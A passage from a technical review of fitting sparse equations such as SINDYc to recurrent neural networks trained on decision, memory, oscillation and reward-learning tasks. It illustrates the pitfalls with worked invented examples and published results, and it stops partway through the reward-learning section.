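The coefficient a₁ represents direct input modulation and p₁ represents indirect input modulation. Selection vector modulation appears in g₁, the coefficient of cy, which multiplies a state by an input. But if the analyst keeps only x, the off-line activity y settles to (p₀ + p₁c)u and the equation becomes

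dx/dt = (a₀ + g₀p₀)u + (a₁ + g₀p₁ + g₁p₀ + g₁p₁)cu

All three mechanisms now contribute to the single coefficient of cu. A one-variable equation can describe the choice correctly without showing how the network selects its evidence.

This complicates Marraffa and colleagues' claim that their analysis can distinguish among the three hypotheses. They observe that the slow curves have nearly the same shape for all contexts and signals, and that their tangents do not turn to align with the input. But a selection vector can turn while the line stays fixed. In the earlier example with dx/dt = gy, the line is the x-axis for every g, and only the selection vector (1, g) changes. Pagan and colleagues assume that the lines are parallel across contexts, having measured an average angle of 1.6° between them in rats.

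The choice of variables can also hide a mechanism. The input enters this type of network as Bu, which is the same in both contexts, so input modulation cannot appear if one linearizes the equation for x, as Mante and colleagues did. In terms of the firing rates r = tanh(x), each unit's input term is (1 − r²) times its entry in Bu. If the context cue moves a unit from x = 0 to x = 1.5, this factor falls from 1 to 0.18. Pagan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with firing rates on 1,000 trained networks. Most still relied mainly on selection vector modulation, so the original conclusion about trained networks held.

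They also built networks with other mixtures of the three mechanisms, and these produced much the same average activity as the monkeys and rats. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) reports a similar result for linear models with inputs, fitted to the monkey recordings. A model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics performed as well as one in which it changed the inputs.

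Valente and colleagues reproduced the activity of a trained decision network with a rank-one network, but Pagan and colleagues show that selection vector modulation requires rank two or higher. So either the trained network mostly used input modulation, or the rank-one copy matched its activity with a different mechanism. The silencing experiment of Valente and colleagues supports a shared mechanism in their network, but it identified which units matter in each context, not which of these three terms they contribute to.

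### Evidence that comes in pulses or fluctuates

Responses to brief pulses reveal more about the mechanism than average activity does. In the rat task of Pagan and colleagues, each trial had 1.3 seconds of randomly timed clicks, averaging 40 per second. Each click came from the left or right and had a high or low pitch. Depending on the context, the rats had to judge which side or which pitch was more common. With direct input modulation, a click's effect on the choice axis differs between contexts immediately. With the other two mechanisms, the difference starts at zero and grows.

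If the difference grows slowly, a click just before the decision should also affect the choice about equally in the two contexts. Pagan and colleagues measured the speed of the neural effect from clicks in the first half of the trial, and the matching behavioral pattern from clicks in the second half. As the theory predicts, the two measures were negatively correlated (−0.73 across seven rats with two features each). The rat data could not separate indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, however, since both develop gradually. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) likewise argues that classical analyses of neural activity cannot tell the candidate mechanisms apart, and that pulsed inputs have an advantage over continuous ones.

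Pagan and colleagues suggest that methods for inferring hidden dynamics might help. One such method, FINDR, from *Flow-field inference from neural data using deep recurrent networks* (2025), uses neural networks to learn a low-dimensional flow from recordings of rats making auditory decisions. Like the polynomials of Marraffa and colleagues, it shows where states move but does not give a short equation.

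Pulses would also help a SINDYc regression on an RNN, because the analyst could observe the same input at many different states and see the network's own dynamics in the gaps between pulses. Models fitted at constant inputs lack this information and may not apply to evidence that changes within a trial.

Marraffa and colleagues suggest that the mean of noisy evidence acts as the constant input. Whether this works depends on how quickly the evidence fluctuates. For example, the input u in the switch dx/dt = x − x³ + u could alternate between 0.7 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.1. With u held at either value, the switch has only one stable fixed point, which is positive for 0.7 and negative for −0.5. If u alternates every 0.1 time units, a state that starts at 0 settles near 1.05, as it would with a constant input of 0.1. If u alternates every 20 time units, the state keeps switching between positive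 and negative values, so the mean is not a useful substitute for the changing input.

Even when the input fluctuates quickly, its mean is enough only if the input enters the equation linearly. The xu² term in the one-unit example produced a leak that depended on the variance of the input, and an equation fitted only at the mean input would leave out that dependence.

The decision network is a demanding case because the arrangement of its fixed points changes as the signal goes from about −0.015 to 0.020. Noise larger than this range would move the signal back and forth across all of it within a trial. Marraffa and colleagues derived equations with noise, but they added the noise to the units rather than to the sensory signals, and only while those signals were off. During that period, the state stays near a stable fixed point and weak noise moves it only slightly. Their theory has therefore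 not yet been tested on the part of the trial in which the network accumulates noisy evidence.

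## Storing a value: the flip-flop task and a remembered angle

A memory should hold its value until a new one arrives and then replace it quickly, whereas an integrator should respond to every input, however small. Researchers have used switching linear equations to model trained networks that remember three on-off values, and a dense polynomial to model those that remember an angle.

### A constructed one-bit memory

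The switch equation used earlier as an invented example is also a memory for one bit:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

Without input, the state rests at 1 or −1, and its sign is the stored bit. The terms x − x³ store the bit because x pushes the state away from 0 and −x³ keeps its magnitude from growing beyond 1. The term u writes a new value.

To flip the bit from −1 to 1, the input must bring the state up to 0 while x − x³ pushes it back down. This push is strongest at x = −0.577, where x − x³ equals −0.385. A steady input of 0.3 therefore can't flip the bit, however long it lasts. It moves the state only to −0.79, and the state returns to −1 when the input ends. A steady input above 0.385 flips the bit if it lasts long enough.

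| Input u | Time needed to get from −1 to 0 | Input × time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.1 |

The terms that store the bit oppose the first half of a write, but once the state passes 0, they complete the second half without further input. The unit from the earlier worked example, which almost integrates, would instead keep most of what a weak input adds when its state is near zero.

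A regression can get the storing terms wrong if the data contain few flips. Compare the equation above with

dx/dt = x³ − x⁵ + u

The second equation also rests at −1 and 1 without input, and small deviations from these values shrink at the same rate, 2. Both equations have two terms besides the input, so a preference for short equations does not favour either. But in the second equation, a steady input needs to exceed only 0.186 to flip the bit. The two equations are barely distinguishable from recordings that stay near −1 and 1. Telling them apart takes recordings of complete flips, in which the state passes through the values in between.

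### The three-bit flip-flop network

Three copies of the one-bit equation, each with its own input, could perform the three-bit flip-flop task, in which a network outputs the sign of the last pulse on each of three channels. Together the copies have 27 fixed points. Eight are stable and lie at the corners of a cube, and the other 19 are unstable and lie between them.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained 100-unit networks on a version of this task. Each trial lasted 25 steps. At every step, each channel carried −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and the output had to change on the same step as the pulse.

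The networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input and the previous state. It multiplies the previous state by these gates to set how much of it to keep, so this type of network has products of state and input built in.

Ordinary training produced the expected stable fixed points at the corners and saddles between them. Smith and colleagues also trained networks jointly with a switching linear model, which uses different linear equations in different regions of the state space. These networks performed the same task with eight marginally stable fixed points, where some deviations neither shrink nor grow noticeably.

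### How the model separates state and input

The switching model starts from the standard linear approximation of a network around a fixed point x*, with the input near a reference value u*:

x(t+1) − x* ≈ J_x (x(t) − x*) + J_u (u(t) − u*)

The recurrent Jacobian J_x contains the derivative of each unit's next value with respect to each unit's current value, so it describes the network's own dynamics near x*. The input Jacobian J_u contains the derivatives with respect to the inputs, so it describes how a small input changes the state near x*.

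For the one-bit equation in continuous time, the corresponding derivatives are 1 − 3x² with respect to the state and 1 with respect to the input. The state derivative is −2 at both stored values and +1 at the unstable point between them. The input derivative is the same everywhere because the input is additive. If J_u differs between fixed points, the input's effect depends on the state, and a SINDYc equation would express this dependence with products of state and input.

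With several fixed points, an analyst has to decide which one to use for each state. The usual choice is the nearest, but that may not be the one that best describes the motion. Smith and colleagues instead trained a small additional network, E, to make the choice. Their switching model has its own state, a, and follows

e(t) = E(a(t))

a(t+1) − e(t) = J_x (a(t) − e(t)) + J_u (u(t) − u*)

with both Jacobians evaluated at the point e(t). The linear model has no recurrent or input weights of its own, since the RNN's weights determine J_x and J_u.

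Joint training adjusts the RNN and E together to reduce four errors:

- the RNN's error on the task
- the switching model's error on the task
- the distance between e and F(e, u*), which is zero if e is a fixed point
- the distance between the states of the RNN and the switching model

For the flip-flop task, Smith and colleagues set u* to 0 and gave these errors weights of 3, 1, 100 and 10.

### Reconstruction errors

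Smith and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the distance between the true and approximated states by the length of the true state vector. They repeated each experiment with 10 random initializations. The second row of the table is for an ungated 128-unit network that had to add up one of two noisy signals, depending on the context.

| Task | Ordinary network, nearest fixed point, one step ahead | Jointly trained network, whole trial |
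|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.385 ± 0.038 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

The jointly trained model had a harder test than the standard method because it used its own predictions throughout each trial, while the standard method received the true state before every step. Smith and colleagues supplied the true state since the standard method's errors otherwise accumulated until its predictions diverged.

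Large inputs may explain part of the standard method's error on the flip-flop task. The linear approximation assumes the input stays close to zero, but at least one of the three channels carries a pulse on 96% of steps.

The two columns describe different networks, however, and joint training rewards a network for being easy to approximate. An error of 0.036 therefore doesn't show that switching linear equations describe an ordinarily trained GRU well. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an ordinary GRU, its fixed points changed from stable corners with saddles to the marginally stable arrangement. So on the flip-flop task the method replaces the network that someone might want to explain with a different one, although it left the arrangement of fixed points much the same on the integration task.

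### Eight points that select their inputs

At each of the eight marginally stable points, J_x typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. A deviation along a direction with eigenvalue 0.975 shrinks to 88% of its original size after five steps and to 53% after 25.

This is probably good enough for the task, because new pulses arrive often. The chance that a channel receives no pulse for five steps in a row is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. A version with rarer pulses would better test whether marginally stable points can hold values for long.

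A marginally stable memory must avoid adding up repeated pulses. If it holds +1 and adds the next +1, it ends at 2, and a single pulse of −1 then does not make the output negative. Smith and colleagues therefore examined how the network responds to each possible pulse at each of the eight points. They multiplied the pulse's effect, given by J_u, by the top nine left eigenvectors of J_x, which are selection vectors like those in the line-attractor account of decisions. The products measure how much of the pulse enters the directions that persist.

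The result was close to zero for every pulse that agreed with the stored value. In the state (−1, 1, −1), for example, the network responded to +1 on the first channel, −1 on the second and +1 on the third, but barely responded to the three opposite pulses. The output weights showed the same pattern, which was necessary because the output had to change immediately.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the linear approximation has no mathematical guarantee at such points. For example, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ have the same linear approximation at 0, dx/dt = 0, but a state displaced from 0 returns to it under the first equation and moves away under the second. A polynomial library with cubic terms could distinguish them.

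### The same behaviour with different equations

Two invented one-channel memories show how the work can move between the state and the input. Both receive −1, 0 or +1 at each step. One corrects its own errors:

x(t+1) = tanh(3x + 6u)

The other relies on the input to do this:

x(t+1) = x + u − xu²

In the self-correcting memory, the autonomous dynamics are tanh(3x), which has stable fixed points near −1 and 1. In the input-reset memory, the autonomous dynamics leave every state unchanged, and a pulse sets the state to exactly u. From a stored −1, a pulse of +1 takes the self-correcting memory to 0.995 and the input-reset memory to 1. Both memories have the same sign after every pulse, so the task alone cannot distinguish them.

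The self-correcting and input-reset memories behave differently if a disturbance moves a stored value from 1 to 0.8. Without input, the self-correcting memory returns to 0.98 in one step, while the input-reset memory stays at 0.8 until the next pulse. If a +1 pulse arrives while the value is 0.8, the input contributes 0.2 to the change in the input-reset memory. In the self-correcting memory, the input contributes only 0.016 and the memory's own dynamics contribute the other 0.184.

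Undisturbed trials would reveal almost none of this, because the state would always be near −1 or 1.

The ordinary GRU resembles the self-correcting memory because its corners are stable, and the jointly trained GRU resembles the input-reset memory. But the comparison is incomplete because Smith and colleagues report the selection analysis only for the jointly trained network. The ordinary GRU may also ignore pulses that agree with its stored values.

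How the experimenter encodes the input also affects the equation. Smith and colleagues gave each channel two input lines, one for −1 and one for +1, so that the network would not need to respond nonlinearly to the input. With p = 1 for a positive pulse and q = 1 for a negative one, the input-reset memory becomes

x(t+1) = x + p − q − xp − xq

A library of degree 2 is enough for this version, but the single-input version needs the cubic term xu². Its library also contains a duplicate column, since u³ equals u when u can only be −1, 0 or 1.

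### A network that remembers an angle

In the MemoryPro task, the network must remember an angle θ through a delay. It receives the angle as two numbers, A cos θ and A sin θ, where A is the stimulus strength. The inputs are identical before the stimulus and during the delay, with the rule and fixation inputs on and the stimulus off. The network therefore has the same fixed points in both periods, and only its starting state differs.

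Driscoll and colleagues describe a network trained on this task alone. Before the stimulus, the state stays at a fixed point in the middle of a ring of other fixed points. Each stimulus creates its own fixed point, and the state moves towards it. When the stimulus ends, the state moves to a nearby part of the ring and stays there during the delay.

Marraffa and colleagues analyzed a 256-unit network of the same design, trained on several tasks. They held the inputs at their delay-period values and used their spectral submanifold method to reduce the network to two variables, η₁ and η₂. Each variable's rate of change is a dense cubic polynomial with up to ten terms.

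They found three fixed points:

- an unstable one, from which the state can leave in two directions
- a stable one
- another unstable one, which they found by solving the fitted equations

Two paths lead from the last of these to the stable point, one around each side, forming a closed loop. Paths like these, which connect different fixed points, are called heteroclinic orbits. States approach the loop quickly and then move slowly along it. Near the stable point, the two slowest decay rates are 0.0496 and 5.0213, so a deviation along the loop takes about 14 time units to halve, compared with 0.14 for a deviation away from it.

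The simulated activity lay within about 0.01 of the fitted surface. Rollouts of the reduced model had an error of about 0.1, roughly three times that of the same group's model of the decision network. If this error is a tenth of the loop's radius and lies entirely along the loop, it is an angular error of about 6°.

### Whether the loop is a ring attractor

*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors (2023)* defines a continuous attractor strictly, as one with no motion along it. A ring attractor in this sense can hold any angle indefinitely, but the loop of Marraffa and colleagues cannot, because every state on it except the unstable fixed point eventually reaches the same stable point.

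Marraffa and colleagues argue that trained networks are unlikely to contain exact rings, because almost any small change in the weights destroys a continuous set of fixed points. Their loop survives such changes because states approach it about 100 times as fast as they move along it.

This invented pair of equations shows how small the difference can be:

dη₁/dt = 2.5η₁(1 − η₁² − η₂²) + 0.05

dη₂/dt = 2.5η₂(1 − η₁² − η₂²)

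Without the 0.05, every point on the circle of radius 1 is a fixed point. Adding it leaves only two fixed points near the circle, a stable one at 0° and an unstable one at 180°. Another unstable fixed point lies near the centre. The rates at the stable point are about 0.05 along the circle and 5 towards it, close to those of the trained network. A stored angle of 90° drifts to 87° after one time unit and to 63° after ten.

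SINDYc with a threshold of 0.1 would delete the 0.05 term and return an exact ring attractor. The mistake would be hard to see in short rollouts. The result would also depend on the choice of coordinates. When they are measured from the unstable point near the centre, the same drift appears as three quadratic terms with coefficients of about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The number of terms in a fitted equation is therefore poor evidence that the ring is perfect.

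Searches for slow points have a similar problem. The speed along this invented loop never exceeds about 0.05, so a search with a speed threshold of 0.05 would return essentially the whole loop, while a threshold of 0.01 would return only the parts within about 12° of the two fixed points.

The disagreement is narrower than the names suggest, because Driscoll and colleagues call their structure an *approximate* ring attractor. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) takes a position between the two, agreeing that small changes destroy exact continuous attractors but showing that a slow manifold remains and that the size of the change limits the memory error. In the invented equations, for example, the angle drifts by at most about 3° per time unit. Whether this drift matters depends on how long the delay lasts and how much accuracy the task requires.

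Marraffa and colleagues claim that their structure appears to be common to all RNNs trained on short-term memory, but one network is not enough evidence for that. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* describes several stable forms that a disturbed continuous attractor can take. A cubic model in two variables is also limited to at most nine isolated fixed points, so it could not represent a ring with, say, 12 stable ones.

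Some trained networks come much closer to a perfect ring. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome (2026)* describes networks with the wiring of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. Training succeeded in 36 of 40 cases, and the successful networks had errors of 0.3° to 1.6° after 40 steps. Each network's slowest multiplier is the factor by which a deviation along the ring changes each time its two-step update runs. In the successful networks, this multiplier was between 0.991 and 1.044. At 0.991, a deviation takes 77 updates to halve. In pilot networks with shuffled wiring, it was between 0.900 and 0.997, and at 0.900 a deviation halves in about seven updates. These networks differ from the MemoryPro one, but the results suggest that drift varies considerably.

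One could test the MemoryPro network by storing many angles and making the delay much longer than in training. The angles would stay spread out on an exact ring. They would gather at one value on the loop that Marraffa and colleagues describe, and at several values on a loop with several stable points.

### What a model of writing would need

Marraffa and colleagues fitted the cubic model with the sensory inputs off, so it describes how the network holds an angle but not how the inputs set that angle. The fixation and rule inputs were on but constant, so the fitted coefficients include their effects, as with constant evidence in the decision models.

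The simplest way to include writing would be to add the stimulus to the ring equations:

dη₁/dt = 2.5η₁(1 − η₁² − η₂²) + u₁

dη₂/dt = 2.5η₂(1 − η₁² − η₂²) + u₂

where u₁ = A cos θ and u₂ = A sin θ. From the centre, a stimulus pushes the state in its own direction, and the other terms then hold that direction. Unlike the one-bit memory, this one has no threshold below which it ignores a steady input. If the network holds 90° and receives a stimulus at 0° with strength 0.5 for two time units, the stored angle moves to about 42°. Additional state-input products could protect the stored angle, as they do in the jointly trained GRU, but nobody can tell from a model fitted without a stimulus whether the trained network has them.

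A SINDYc library for this problem would need the two reduced variables, the two stimulus inputs and their products, which gives 35 candidates per equation up to degree 3. Degree 3 may be too low, because Driscoll and colleagues report that the waiting point at the centre of the ring was stable. If the fixed points all lie in one plane, a line through the stable centre and the stable ring crosses five of them, alternately stable and unstable. A polynomial needs degree 5 to produce five such points, which increases the library to 126 candidates. Adding the fixation input to cover the response as well raises the number to 252.

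Two variables may also be too few, because the plane that contains the ring during the delay may not contain the network's states while the stimulus is on. The analyst should therefore choose the reduced variables using data from both periods together.

Ordinary trials are poor data for this fit. The stimulus always arrives while the state is near the centre, so the state moves in roughly the direction of the stimulus. If the two directions match exactly, η₁u₂ equals η₂u₁ at every moment, and the regression cannot separate these products. The difference between them turns a stored angle towards a new one, so ordinary trials contain almost no information about overwriting. The analyst would need to present new angles while the network still holds old ones.

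The stimulus strength A must also vary. If A is always 1 when the stimulus is on, then u₁³ + u₁u₂² equals u₁, and the library contains redundant columns. The stimulus duration should vary as well. As Versteeg and colleagues note, inputs in these tasks change abruptly between phases and stay constant within them, so each ordinary trial has only one switch into the stimulus period and one out of it.

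For weak inputs, the analyst can check the fitted writing terms against the network's weights. In the networks of Driscoll and colleagues, the effect of a small input on the rate of change is

J_u = (1/τ) diag(σ′(W_rec x + W_in u + b)) W_in

where σ′ is the slope of the softplus and diag(…) places the units' slopes on the diagonal of a matrix. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the input Jacobian that Smith and colleagues use, but computing it requires no joint training and leaves the network unchanged. Evaluating it at points around the loop would show how strongly a weak stimulus initially pushes each stored angle, and in which direction.

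## An input that sets an oscillation's frequency

A memory network's state has to stay constant once it has stored a value, but the state of a network that produces a sine wave has to keep changing for as long as its input is on, at a speed the input determines. The published model closest to a SINDYc equation for a sine-wave network is a dense polynomial by Marraffa and colleagues, which contains products of state and input.

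### The sine-wave network

In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained 20 networks of 100 units on this task. Apart from added noise, each network follows the same equation as the decision network of Marraffa and colleagues, with τ = 10 milliseconds. The input u is a single number that stays constant during a trial. The output, a weighted sum of the values tanh(x), must be a sine wave at the frequency that u specifies.

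Training used 51 input levels u from about 0.27 to 1.25, with target frequencies ω evenly spaced from 1 to 6 radians per second. The targets therefore lie on the line ω = 5.1u − 0.375.

The networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* learned a similar task. For each frequency, their activity circled a different fixed point in a roughly two-dimensional region. The linear approximation around each fixed point had a pair of complex eigenvalues, so nearby states rotate around it. The rotation rate closely followed the requested frequency in every type of network that learned the task, including ungated ones that only add their input.

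### Why a linear oscillator needs a product term

Adding an input to a linear oscillator can't change its frequency. Take this invented pair of equations:

dη₁/dt = −2η₂ + u

dη₂/dt = 2η₁

With u = 0, the state circles the origin at 2 radians per time unit, so one turn takes 3.14 time units. With u = 1, it circles the point (0, 0.5) in the same time. If we measure η₂ from 0.5, the equations become those for u = 0. In any linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu, a constant input moves the fixed point, but A alone determines the motion around it.

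To change the frequency, the input has to multiply the state:

dη₁/dt = −(ω₀ + cu)η₂

dη₂/dt = (ω₀ + cu)η₁

With ω₀ = 2 and c = 1, an input of 1 raises the rotation rate from 2 to 3 and shortens each turn to 2.09 time units. The centre stays at the origin.

The trained networks only add their input, but a product can still arise when an analyst leaves out some of the variables. Suppose the rotation rate is 2 + y, where y is the activity of another part of the network:

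dη₁/dt = −(2 + y)η₂

dη₂/dt = (2 + y)η₁

dy/dt = −10y + 10u

Here the input only adds to the rate of change of y. Starting from zero, y comes within 1% of a constant input in about 0.46 time units, and the rotation rate is then almost exactly 2 + u. An equation for η₁ and η₂ alone would therefore need the products uη₁ and uη₂. The curvature of the tanh can supply products of states such as yη₂.

### The reduced model at one frequency

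Marraffa and colleagues first held the input constant at the value that corresponds to a 1.9 Hz oscillation. They found an unstable fixed point from which nearby states spiral outwards, while activity in the remaining directions decays. Their spectral submanifold method gave a curved two-dimensional surface that contains the lasting motion. They described the shape of the surface with a cubic polynomial and the motion on it with two equations, each a sixth-order polynomial with up to 28 terms.

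The fitted equations have a stable limit cycle. The reduced model oscillates at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz, a difference of about 0.5%.

One of the units is probably wrong, because 1.9 Hz is about 12 radians per second, twice the fastest training target. The list of targets includes 1.9, but in radians per second. The 0.5% agreement is the same in either unit.

The model reproduces the path of the activity less well than its frequency. The simulated activity lay within about 0.02 of the fitted surface on average, but rollouts had an error of about 0.5, five times that of the same group's memory model. Timing errors may explain much of the rollout error. A limit cycle corrects a state that is too far in or out, but not one that is ahead or behind. On a circle of radius 1, a lag of 29° puts two states 0.5 apart. Two oscillators at 1.91 and 1.92 Hz would take about eight seconds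 to build up that lag, but an error made before the state reaches the cycle could cause a lasting lag much sooner. Comparing frequency, amplitude and timing separately would show how much of the error matters for the task.

### Adding the input to the polynomial

To cover many frequencies with one model, Marraffa and colleagues included the input in the polynomial:

dη_ℓ/dt = Σ a_ijk^(ℓ) η₁ⁱ η₂ʲ uᵏ, with i + j + k ≤ 4 and ℓ = 1, 2

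Each equation has 35 terms:

- 15 without the input, including a constant
- 4 powers of the input alone, from u to u⁴
- 16 products of state and input, such as uη₁, uη₂² and u²η₁η₂

The two equations have 70 coefficients in total. Their terms are the same ones that a SINDYc library would contain for two state variables and one input at degree 4, but SSMLearn keeps all of them.

The products uη₂ in the first equation and uη₁ in the second can change the rotation rate, as in the invented oscillator. Higher-order products let the input's effect vary around the cycle or grow nonlinearly with u. The fixed point also has to move, because each frequency has its own, and the terms containing only powers of u help to move it.

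Marraffa and colleagues report that this model's frequencies match the network's to within 0.1. They don't give a unit, but if it is the same as for the other frequencies, the error is ten times the difference they found at 1.9 and as large as the gap between neighbouring training targets. The model would then capture the overall relation between input and frequency, but it might give one input the frequency that belongs to the next.

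Part of the lost accuracy may come from the model's lower polynomial order. When the input is fixed, the model reduces to a fourth-order polynomial with 15 terms per equation, compared with 28 in the model for one frequency. A sixth-order polynomial that included u would have 84 terms per equation. SINDYc could start from this larger library and ideally keep only the higher-order terms that improve the fit.

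### Rotation at zero input

The terms without u describe the network at zero input, which it never receives in training. Extending the line of training targets to u = 0 gives a rotation rate of −0.375, which is slow rotation in the opposite direction. The real network might do something quite different, such as settle at a fixed point.

A reference value within the training range is more useful. If v = u − 0.76 measures the input from the middle of the range, the same line becomes ω = 3.5 + 5.1v. The network's "own" rotation rate is then 3.5 instead of −0.375.

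Centring the input in this way also helps the regression. When inputs are spread evenly from 0.27 to 1.25, u and u² have a correlation of about 0.99, so their coefficients are hard to estimate separately. After centring, the correlation between v and v² is zero.

### What pruning has to preserve

A standard limit-cycle equation shows which terms a sparse model would need. *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015) uses it as a target and constructs a network with 30 hidden units that closely reproduces its motion. With a radius of 1, a rotation rate of 2 + u in place of the original constant rate and an added factor g, it becomes

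dη₁/dt = −(2 + u)η₂ + gη₁(1 − η₁² − η₂²)

dη₂/dt = (2 + u)η₁ + gη₂(1 − η₁² − η₂²)

This model uses only 10 of the 70 terms in the polynomial of Marraffa and colleagues. The terms with g push states inside the circle outwards and states outside it inwards, so they set the amplitude, while the other terms set the frequency.

If g is 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 deletes all the amplitude terms. This leaves the linear oscillator with a product term, which has the right frequency at every input but no limit cycle, so a state that starts at radius 0.5 stays there. In the original equations at u = 0, the same state reaches radius 0.9 after about 25 time units, or eight turns. This error would not show up in a rollout that starts on the original limit cycle.

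Recording only the settled oscillation would cause the same problem even without a threshold. On the circle, η₁² + η₂² = 1, so the columns for η₁³ and η₁η₂² add up to the column for η₁. The amplitude terms cancel exactly, so the data contain no information about g. To estimate g, the analyst also needs recordings of activity that starts inside and outside the cycle.

Pruning also has to keep the product terms in both equations. SINDYc selects terms for each equation separately, so it could keep uη₁ in the second and lose uη₂ in the first. Leaving out the amplitude terms, the result is

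dη₁/dt = −2η₂

dη₂/dt = (2 + u)η₁

which rotates at an average rate of √(2(2 + u)). At u = 1, this is 2.45 instead of 3, and the path is an ellipse instead of a circle. An analyst could prevent this by requiring the two products to have equal and opposite coefficients, but only if the chosen coordinates justify that constraint.

Small terms can matter because errors in the rotation rate accumulate. Suppose the true rate is 2 + u + 0.05u² and thresholding removes the 0.05u² term. If u stays at 1, the model's rate is less than 2% too low, so the error over one short step is tiny. But after about 63 time units, the model is half a turn behind and its output has the wrong sign. The threshold for this task should therefore depend partly on how well the model predicts frequency across inputs.

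### How coordinates change the number of terms

The equations for the invented limit cycle have only ten terms because the cycle is a circle centred at the origin. Describing the same motion in other coordinates takes a different number of terms. The table gives the total number of terms in both equations, with g = 1.

| Coordinates | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| Radius and angle | 4 |
| η₁ and η₂, as above | 10 |
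| η₁ + η₂ and η₂ | 14 |
| η₁ + 0.5 and η₂ | 16 |
| η₁ + 0.5u and η₂ | 19 |

The 14-term version comes from replacing η₁ with ζ₁ = η₁ + η₂. The rotation part of the first equation changes from −(2 + u)η₂ to (2 + u)(ζ₁ − 2η₂), which expands to four terms instead of two. The squared radius η₁² + η₂² becomes ζ₁² − 2ζ₁η₂ + 2η₂², which adds a cubic term to each equation.

Every coefficient in these versions is at least 0.1 in size, so a threshold of 0.1 would not remove the extra terms. Sparse regression searches for a short equation only in the coordinates it is given, so a result with 14 or 16 terms would not show that the network's dynamics were more complicated than the ten-term equation.

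In the 19-term version, the centre of the cycle moves by 0.5 for each unit of input. The trained networks' fixed points also differ between frequencies. Coordinates that follow the centre would restore the ten-term form, but only while the input is constant, because a changing input adds the du/dt term described earlier in these coordinates.

In terms of radius r and angle θ, the equations are

dr/dt = r − r³

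dθ/dt = 2 + u

and the input is now purely additive. The task therefore needs a state-input product only in coordinates like η₁ and η₂, in which the output is a weighted sum of the variables. The radius and angle are easier to interpret, but the analyst needs to know where the centre is to calculate them, and the angle jumps by a full turn at some point on every cycle.

A useful compromise might be to rescale η₁ and η₂ at one reference input to make the cycle as circular as possible, then fit the sparse equation. This probably wouldn't reduce the model of Marraffa and colleagues to ten terms. They needed a sixth-order polynomial at a single frequency, which suggests that the motion, at least in their coordinates, is less regular than in the invented example.

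### Two variables and a 100-unit network

Krause and colleagues examined how much of the weight matrix the task requires. They measured how much removing a direction from the matrix would change the network's next state, starting from many states along its usual paths. They rebuilt the matrix from the directions with the largest effects. For the sine-wave task, 29 directions were enough to keep the error within four times that of the original network. An example network needed 86 components when they kept the largest components of the matrix instead.

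These 29 directions are consistent with a model that has two variables and an input. The surface for each frequency is curved and shifts as the input changes, so together the surfaces can extend through many flat dimensions. But the directions suggest that a flat projection chosen at one frequency may work poorly at others. The choice of states matters too, because performance was much worse when Krause and colleagues chose the directions from random states instead of the paths the network follows.

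They also trained networks to produce up to five sine waves at once, each with its own input. If each wave needs two reduced variables, five waves need ten variables and five inputs, and a fourth-order library has 3,876 terms per equation. If the waves are independent and the coordinates separate them, five copies of the invented limit cycle would need only 50 terms across all ten equations. Principal components could easily mix several waves in one variable, which would make each equation much longer. Sparse regression would therefore be more useful here than with a single wave, but it would also depend more on finding coordinates that separate the waves.

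## Learning from reward: equations extracted from networks fitted to choices

A learner who relies on past rewards has to integrate them, much as the decision network integrates evidence, but an observer usually sees only the learner's choices, not the running total. Researchers have therefore trained RNNs to predict the choices of people and animals, then searched the networks for these unobserved variables. One such method, SPICE, fits sparse equations to the network's memory, with reward as an input. It is the closest published method to fitting SINDYc to an RNN's hidden state, but its networks are trained to imitate a learner, so the equations are meant to describe the person rather than the network.

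### The two-armed bandit

In a two-armed bandit task, a participant chooses between two options over many trials. Each option gives a reward with its own probability, and the participant sees only the outcome of the chosen option. The probabilities often drift, so the participant has to keep learning.

The standard model stores a value Q for each option and updates the value of the chosen one:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

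Here r is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, and the rule is known as the Rescorla–Wagner model. The learner picks option 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

where a larger β means that the learner picks the option with the higher value more consistently.

The update is the same as Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr, which is a leaky unit with reward as its input. With α = 0.3, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147.

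If r is the only input, the autonomous dynamics are (1 − α)Q, a decay towards zero. But r = 0 doesn't mean that nothing happened. It means that the learner chose the option and got no reward, so this split counts learning from failure as part of the learner's own dynamics. One can instead treat the choice as a second input, with c = 1 for the chosen option and c = 0 for the other:

Q ← Q + αcr − αcQ

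At c = 0 the value stays constant, and all the learning is in terms that contain an input. The learner is the same in both versions.

### Different rates for success and failure

Many models allow people to learn faster from success than from failure, or the reverse. Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 0.3 after a reward and 0.1 after no reward. A reward then changes Q to 0.7Q + 0.3, and no reward changes it to 0.9Q. One equation covers both cases:

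Q ← 0.9Q + 0.3r − 0.2rQ

The coefficient of the state-input product rQ is the negative of the difference between the two learning rates, so this term drops out of the equation when the rates are equal.

This term has a large effect on what the learner comes to expect. If an option pays half the time, the average value settles at 0.75, because successes count for more than failures. If it pays 90% of the time, the average settles at 0.96. Now suppose that a regression on data from the 50% option drops the product and refits the other two terms. The result is about

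Q ← 0.895Q + 0.154r

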